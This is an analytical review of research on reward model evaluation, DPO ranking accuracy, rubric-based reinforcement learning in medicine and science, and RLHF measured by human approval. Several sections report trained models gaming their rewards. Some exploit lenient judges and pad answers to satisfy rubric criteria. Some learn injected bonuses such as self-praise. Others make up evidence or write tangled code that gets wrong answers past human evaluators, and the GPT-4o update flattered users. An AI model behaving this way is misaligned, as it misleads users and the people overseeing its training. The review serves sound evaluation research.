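*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that benchmarks compare many good and bad answers from a variety of models. It also recommends that the good and bad answers differ in little besides correctness, since otherwise a reward model can pass by recognising style. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* describes a maths benchmark built along similar lines. Scores on that benchmark correlated strongly with the results of optimised policies, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated only weakly. But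 Kim and colleagues caution against designing a benchmark purely to predict overoptimisation, because the benchmarks that predicted it best were worse at predicting some other results.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, instead checked their benchmark, PPE, against actual tuned models. According to LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, nine reward models each chose the training pairs for a separate DPO run on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the results come from 12,190 human votes on Chatbot Arena. Human votes are a big improvement on a simulated gold reward. Lai and colleagues object that DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so the experiment can't show what happens when a policy keeps generating new answers as it is trained to increase reward.

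A benchmark score also doesn't show which abilities a reward model will change. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used RLHF as the first reinforcement learning stage for 8B and 14B models. They report that it improved reasoning far more than they would expect from preference tuning, partly by making answers less verbose.

### The same gap inside DPO

DPO does without a separate reward model, but a tuned policy can still rank answers by how probable it finds them. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, count a pair as correct if the policy gives the winning answer at least as much probability as the losing one. This differs from the accuracy of DPO's implied reward, which compares each probability with the starting model's. Most preference-tuned models they tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly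 on common datasets. These are the results on AlpacaFarm's validation pairs:

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly | Using average probability per token | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 53% | 99% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 54% | 93% |

The ideal result is what the model would achieve if training optimised its objective perfectly on people's true preferences. It depends on $\beta$, so the table gives the median over a range of values. The first column is below 50% because every extra token lowers an answer's total probability, and winning answers tend to be longer. But even the per-token figures are barely above chance.

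This happens because the DPO loss rewards a change relative to the starting model rather than a correct final ranking. Let $c$ be the log-ratio of the losing answer's probability to the winning answer's under the starting model. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks the pair correctly only once its loss on that pair has fallen to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. The loss starts at $-\log\sigma(0)$, or about 0.69.

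With $\beta = 0.1$, if the starting model finds the loser about seven times more probable, $c$ is 2 and the loss has to fall only to 0.60 to correct the ranking. If $c$ is 20, the loss has to fall to 0.13, and by then the pair's weight in the gradient is about a quarter of its initial value. A value of 20 isn't unusual, since a difference of 0.1 in log probability per token adds up to 20 over 200 tokens. Training can therefore greatly reduce the average loss by improving every pair somewhat, without correcting many wrong rankings. When Chen and colleagues tuned Pythia 2.8B, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of its initially wrong rankings by the point of lowest validation loss.

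DPO may still improve what a model writes, since users see a new answer rather than the model's ranking of two old ones. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose together with Pythia's win rate, as judged by GPT-4. As the weights moved further from the starting model, ranking accuracy and the loss on test pairs kept improving, but the win rate fell. SimPO reports much the same pattern with larger margins. Chen and colleagues speculate that widening the gap between winning and losing answers eventually damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

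### One problem, two literatures

Translation researchers have long studied how to evaluate an evaluator, and WMT has compared metrics with human judgement since 2007. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job but that researchers in the two fields rarely read each other's work. He sampled up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and sorted the works they cite by keywords. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to work on reward models or reinforcement learning, while citations between the fields made up less than 10%. Keywords sort papers crudely, but the gap is large and was stable over the years.

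Gehrmann also ran two small tests to show what the separation costs. In the first, he gave the 2022 version of CometKiwi, which has 550 million parameters, the hard translation pairs from a multilingual reward-model benchmark. These are its accuracies beside those of the two best language models:

| Translation | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 80 | 79 | 86 |
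| English to German | 61 | 69 | 68 |
| German to English | 71 | 62 | 59 |
| Chinese to English | 77 | 76 | 59 |

The old metric clearly wins in one direction and clearly loses in another, which is still impressive for its size. The benchmark paper had concluded that hard translations call for more sophisticated methods, but it should have included the old metric.

The second test involved judging whether a summary's claims come from the article it summarizes. Prompted language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.42 to 0.50 with human judgements. A dedicated metric reached 0.59, but it had an advantage because it was trained on data from the same collection. The language models were general judges rather than trained reward models, so the test provides little evidence about reward models specifically.

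Gehrmann's more useful suggestion is to borrow testing methods from translation research. Translation researchers check separately whether a metric ranks whole systems correctly and whether it ranks individual translations correctly, since a metric can do one without the other. He also wants reward-model benchmarks to check calibration, meaning whether the difference between two scores reflects how much the responses differ in quality. He cites Frick and colleagues' finding that pessimistic summaries of a reward model's results predict the tuned policy's performance better than the average does.

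He doesn't want the two fields to merge. If everyone drew rewards and reported scores from the same few models and benchmarks, developers would overfit to them, and fewer independent measures would remain to reveal the overfitting.

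## Medical and science answers trained on rubrics

A reward model scores an answer without giving reasons, so developers can't easily tell what it rewards. For open-ended questions in fields such as medicine and science, many now use rubrics instead. A language model checks each answer against a list of criteria for that question, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets.

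This reward can still rise without the answers improving if the judge credits criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* and found both.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, and the judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion is true of the answer and to 0 if it isn't. Mahmoud and colleagues compute the reward as

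$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A negative weight marks something the answer should avoid, so an answer earns those points by not doing it.

Suppose a parent asks what to do about an eight-week-old baby with a temperature of 38.5 °C. A fever at that age needs urgent medical attention.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
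| Says that a doctor must see the baby urgently | 5 | Yes | No |
| Lists at least three warning signs | 4 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | 3 | No | Yes |
| Advises regular feeds | 3 | No | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin | −5 | No | No |

Answer A is a single sentence telling the parent to go to hospital now, and it scores (5 + 5)/20 = 0.50. Answer B is a long page of advice that never mentions the urgency, and it scores (4 + 3 + 3 + 5)/20 = 0.75. If B also gave a dangerous dose of paracetamol, its score would stay the same, because no criterion covers doses. These are faults in the rubric, but the judge can also make mistakes. If B listed only two warning signs and the judge credited that criterion anyway, B would get 0.75 instead of the correct 0.55.

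### When the judge is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. In each field, they trained the model twice and changed only the training judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o mini, which is cheap to run, and the strong judge was gpt-oss-120b.

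A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. On the untrained model's answers, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both fields, while GPT-4o mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. When GPT-4o mini disagreed with the majority, it was usually too generous.

Their main measure is the exploitation rate, the share of newly earned credit that the panel rejects:

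$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums cover every criterion of every test prompt. $N_t$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but didn't at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier. $J_t$ is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies (14B and 32B) trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

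The exploitation rate covers only new credit, so it rises when genuine gains run out as well as when false ones multiply. A policy with a rising rate may still have learned something. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's rubric score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 before falling to 0.36. The training reward kept rising, so it didn't show that the useful part of training was over.

GPT-5.4 also described the error in each of 53,447 false credits. In 36% of them the judge had given credit when the answer met only part of a criterion, in 35% it had credited something the answer did not state, and in 29% it had accepted a related idea or merely the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge seems to make fewer mistakes of the same kinds.

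Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show more directly that a flaw in the judge can cause the damage. They added a known flaw to a judge's score, such as a bonus of 0.5 for answers that praise themselves, and tracked the score with and without the bonus. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to earn the bonus, and the training reward then kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell.

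Before training on medical questions, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on the medical test. It scored 47.4 after training without a bonus, but only 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. Bonuses for certain words or for blessings also lowered its score by several points compared with training without a bonus. Its scores on Arena-Hard, the chat benchmark, hardly changed with those two bonuses, so a general chat test could easily have missed the problem.

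### HealthBench as an outside check

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested their medical models on 1,000 of the 5,000 medical conversations in HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 was the judge.

| Training step | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

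With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then fell. The paper reports that this drop erased 25% of the earlier gain, but its figures give about 19%. The policy still ended well above its starting point.

HealthBench is a fairly independent check on the training judge here, because the training prompts and rubrics came from elsewhere and a different model graded the answers. Not every paper that reports HealthBench scores has this separation. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), the policies were trained on 4,000 HealthBench examples and tested on the other 1,000. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes training and testing on one subset of HealthBench, and Wang and colleagues also used HealthBench for training in their medical runs. HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, so it may share the faults of the training rubrics.

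### A measure that needs no judge

Running three large judges throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint they put the rubric $C$ in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers to each of 300 test prompts, and average

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,C)$$

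where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The result is normally negative. It approaches zero as the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it writes with the rubric in view.

Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13 points of panel score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when stopping where the training reward peaked. The difference isn't large, but measuring the gap requires no outside model.

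In the same experiment, the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine with the rubric in its prompt, about twice the best score that training achieved without the rubric. Much of the training seems to have taught the policy to guess a rubric's criteria. We can't tell from the gap between these scores whether those criteria are the right ones.

### When the rubric is wrong

The medical policy that trained with the strong judge looked like a success on every measure so far. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. With the rubric in hand, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. (The paper's table of verdicts, which leaves out ties, gives 86% and 82%.)

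The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The other runs followed the same pattern. Training with the strong judge roughly halved the fall in overall quality in medicine and reduced it more in science, but even the best science policy beat its untrained version only 37.6% of the time.

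Automatic judges usually favour longer answers, but these preferred the shorter ones. Their instructions may explain part of this. The judges were told to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. That comes close to describing the two models being compared, so the verdict given without a rubric is less neutral than it seems.

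Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward inclusion too heavily. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

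*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric from the same collection that shows the problem. The question is only about the typical age range of children who get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. The rubric calls for a brief answer that keeps to the age range, but it also calls for a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and the exact phrase "ligament laxity".

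The proposed cause is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. The trained model's answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost no relationship with the number of criteria met (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test the cause directly by training a policy on rubrics with a different balance.

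They also note that the effects were weaker on HealthBench, where inclusion has only 76.1% of the weight. Overall quality fell by 0.24 points there instead of 1.02. But neither the policy nor the judges who gave those ratings had seen HealthBench's rubrics, so the rubrics can't explain that difference.

### Missing criteria or the wrong sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal and attributes it to rewards that add up points across criteria. An answer can then miss the most important criterion and make up the points on easy ones, as Answer B did above.

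The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics and scored it on two parts of HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a smaller set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. After training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Whether HealthBench shows an improvement or a decline therefore depends on which criteria a paper reports.

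To test how an answer's content affects its reward, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and scored them again. Naming one more checklist item, without explaining it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than rewording an answer without changing its meaning did.

They then retrained the model with various changes. ProRubric, their own method, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a description of what a good answer achieves and what would make an answer fail. An answer gets credit for a group only if it satisfies the whole description.

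| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum, with important criteria weighted more | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Sum, with a strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

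Shortening the answers or changing the weights had almost no effect. The KL penalty restored appropriateness mostly by preventing the policy from learning. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that summing the criterion scores is part of the problem.

It is probably not the whole problem, since about two thirds of the loss remained. Another of the paper's experiments supports the explanation that Mahmoud and colleagues prefer. The researchers kept the sum and added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as with grouping. They don't count this as part of their method because the new criterion covers much the same thing as the physicians' criteria, but the result still shows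 that a missing criterion matters too.

Supervised fine-tuning scored highest on appropriateness, at 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. The fine-tuned model learned to imitate RubricHub's published answers, each the best of six by rubric score. The comparison is uneven because the model didn't generate those answers itself. It also lost about 5 points on each of two tests of medical and scientific knowledge. Still, the result suggests that a rubric can be safe for choosing among a few answers but harmful as a target for hundreds of training steps.

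### Changing the judge

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) kept the rubrics fixed and trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five different judges, each of which gave one overall score per answer. HealthBench scores ranged from 29.6 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 33.9 with GPT-4o mini, compared with 25.7 for the untrained model. The choice of judge therefore changed the score by up to 4.3 points, about half of the largest gain over the untrained model.

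GPT-4o mini, the weak judge in the earlier experiment, ranked first as a training judge here, and gpt-oss-120b ranked third. GPT-4o mini also graded the test, but the ranking was similar when GLM-5.3-Flash graded it. The limit on answer length had a larger effect than the choice of grader. On a subset of the test with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b as judge scored 20.8, below the untrained model's 26.6, and 97% of the trained policy's answers ran to about the limit. The ranking of training judges can evidently depend on how long an answer the test allows.

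Liu and colleagues also trained a policy on the average of two judges' ratings, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. It scored 30.7, between the 29.6 and 33.8 of policies trained with each judge alone. The score rose to 34.7 when they ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most. The best result, 36.4, came from pairing DeepSeek V3.1 with GPT-4o mini, giving more weight to whichever was more confident, and again ignoring strong disagreements.

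That is 2.5 points better than the best single judge, but the gain may not be reliable. Liu and colleagues chose the cut-off for disagreement on part of HealthBench itself, where the score was 31.4 with no answers ignored, 27.3 with 2% ignored, 33.0 with 5% and 30.1 with 9%. It's hard to see why ignoring 2% would hurt when ignoring 5% helps, so chance differences between training runs may explain much of the variation. On a science test, where they trained every model five times, the combination scored 41.2 and the best single judge 40.6, which is not a significant difference.

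### Changing the rubric

Rubric dropout hides a random part of each rubric at every training step, so no criterion is a constant target. The judge scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the models' answers to HealthBench's hard questions and to ResearchQA, a science benchmark. The table compares training on full rubrics with training that hides about half the criteria. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

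| Model and test | Full rubric: peak | Full rubric: late | Dropout: peak | Dropout: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Dropout makes the decline smaller but barely raises the peak, so a developer who could run a stronger judge occasionally and stopped at the best checkpoint would gain little from it. Dropout is more useful to a developer who has only the training reward, which rose to about 98% in medicine with or without dropout.

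Nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4B medical model, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with the same dropout setting. The two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1 late in training, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The large gains in science are probably real, but the medical gains could be due to chance.

Independent dropout can hide a criterion but leave a near-copy of it in place. Yang and colleagues also tried hiding similar criteria together, which improved the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain comes from a comparison with the weaker of the two 4B medical runs. Hiding similar criteria together did worse than the stronger run.

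Developers can also repair rubrics before training. In *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026), a single language model writes a bad answer that earns full marks, confirms that it is bad and revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. One original rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics generated in one step. Ranking accuracy doesn't reliably predict training results, but policies trained on the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

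*ConRub-Med* (2026) keeps medical criteria that several models agree on. This reduces the influence of any one model's oddities, but it can't add a criterion that all of them overlook. The paper cites evidence of a persistent gap between rubrics from experts and rubrics from models.

### How far to trust the panel

All of these studies use language models to decide when another language model's verdict is wrong, but Mahmoud and colleagues also checked their panel against medical and science experts. The experts had marked individual criteria as met or not met for 100 prompts in each field. Each score below is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and 100 would be perfect agreement.

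| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

By this test the panel is hardly better than the strong training judge. When gpt-oss-120b credits a criterion and the panel rejects it, we have little reason to assume the panel is right, so some of the 15–28% exploitation under the strong judge may be the panel's own mistakes. The paper calls its exploitation rates lower bounds because all three members must reject a criterion. That holds only if the members don't make the same mistakes, but each agreed with the other two on 95–97% of criteria, so they may share some. The results for GPT-4o mini are better supported, since the experts' marks also show that it is the worse judge and HealthBench scores show the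 same late decline.

The experts marked single criteria and did not compare whole answers. Nobody has therefore checked the most striking finding, that the panel prefers the untrained model when it has no rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a reason for caution. Two judges without rubrics, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, compared its trained and untrained models. These are the shares of clear verdicts in favour of the untrained model:

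| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The two judges reached opposite conclusions about the same science answers. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently gave more weight to the extra material than to the added length. It is therefore unclear whether rubric training made the science answers worse, but it seems to have helped on writing tasks.

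The evidence in medicine is stronger, because judges from four companies all rated the untrained model higher. The size of the damage is less certain, because a judge from the same family as the training judge measured a fall in appropriateness of 8.2 points instead of 28.1. Physicians could resolve this by comparing whole answers without knowing which model wrote them, but neither paper reports such a test.

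## Models trained on human approval and measured by human approval

Earlier sections often used human ratings as the final check on automatic scores. That check is weaker when the model was also trained on human approval, because anything raters tend to miss can raise both the training signal and the reported metric. Ziegler and colleagues suspected this in 2019, when their labellers kept choosing copied sentences. The same problem has since appeared in a controlled experiment, in an update to ChatGPT and on the best-known public leaderboard of chat models.

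### Wrong answers that people approve

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model answered questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. It chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, it wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests, 34 on average.

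They tuned 7B models with PPO. For question answering, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This imitated how people check code, since evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with those verdicts.

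For each task, evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 questions before and after tuning, without knowing which version wrote them. The 35 readers came from a freelancing site, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The 10 programmers were students who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
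|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so a paper reporting only human approval would have shown a gain that was almost entirely false. The last column is the false-positive rate on questions the model got wrong both before and after tuning. In the first row, the evaluators' accuracy was below chance after tuning.

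The evaluators don't seem to have become careless. The readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for over 70% of the readers and nine of the ten programmers, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people.

The evaluators' comments suggest what changed. Before tuning, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After tuning, it argued consistently and made up evidence that sounded relevant. The tuned programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which forced evaluators to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its layout made the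 mistake easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Correctness then improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed training signals caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. They infer that RLHF can make a model seem to improve when it hasn't, and that developers who spot-check a few answers may be fooled too.

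The time limits probably matter a lot. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes most people about 15 minutes to read, so a reader with three minutes has to rely on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limits or the evaluators' expertise, so we don't know how much of the effect would remain if people had an hour. Still, three minutes is longer than the minute or so that people may spend on a vote in Chatbot Arena. With only ten programmers, the evidence for their higher error rate is borderline (p = 0.049).

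### Could the model have learned the right answers?

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll raise a more serious objection, about the training itself, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR conference blog. They examined the code and found that the question-answering model saw only the beginning of each passage during tuning, and that the reward model saw none of it. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When they reran the original code, the tuned model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

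They then gave both models the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they went back to the missing and shortened passages while keeping the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortened passages therefore can't fully explain the original result.

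Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with the Arena reward model and didn't repeat the human evaluation. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut off, but they didn't retrain the model for that task. They report that Wen and colleagues consider the limited information part of the design, because real judges often can't check a long source. That is a reasonable defence of a reward model that never sees the passage, but a weaker one of hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer the question.

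The human results still show that when a training signal can't detect errors, a model can become better at getting errors past people. The paper was meant to show that ordinary RLHF has this effect, but these results don't show that. Chandna and colleagues consider the risk plausible, especially for future models, but think the reported effects are much too large.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

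On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the developers had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, says that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and gives no figures, so outsiders can't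 tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

The update had passed most of the checks before release. Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small share of users who received the new version seemed to like it. The main warning came from expert testers who spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy.

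No test before release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's guidelines for its models discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Managers gave good metrics more weight than a few people's unease, a decision OpenAI now calls wrong.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences, and usage among the things such tests measure. A model trained on thumbs data should do well on a test that counts thumbs. This is another case of metric interference, with user feedback in place of a translation metric. Side-by-side preferences and usage are different measurements, but flattering answers may improve them too.

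The timing of the feedback may also have hidden the harm, because people click a thumb right after reading a reply. Someone told that quitting their job tomorrow is a brave idea may like the reply but, a month later, regret having followed it. The first account similarly states that the developers hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let users choose among several personalities. It also said that it would:

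- add sycophancy tests to its checks before release;
- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early;
- announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

These are sensible changes, and the sycophancy tests address the most obvious gap. Other models need such tests too, because Olmo 3 became more sycophantic after DPO while its benchmark averages rose.

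### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

Chatbot Arena uses human approval on a much larger scale. LMSYS, a research organisation, launched the site in 2023, and it later became LMArena and then Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt, and the site selects two unnamed models and shows their answers. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and learns which models wrote the answers only after voting.

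*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported on the first 240,000 votes and found that they agreed well with expert raters. Developers now widely cite the ranking. Some also train on the votes, as Wen and colleagues did for one of their reward models.

Win rates alone would be unfair because some models face stronger opponents than others. The site therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and rescales the estimated strengths into scores. A lead of 100 points means a model should win about 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points about 52%.

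People's votes have some of the same biases as automatic judges. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a ranking that corrects for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method, which adds style terms to the regression:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

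Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' strengths. The $z$ terms are the differences between the answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, and each $\gamma$ measures how strongly the corresponding difference affects votes. The length term starts from the difference in length divided by the total length of both answers. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives 0.02, so the same 20 extra tokens count for less in long answers, where they are harder to notice.

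Length had by far the largest effect of the four. With the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts. Like AlpacaEval's length correction, this one can overcorrect. Li and colleagues hope to run randomised trials to measure the effect of style directly.

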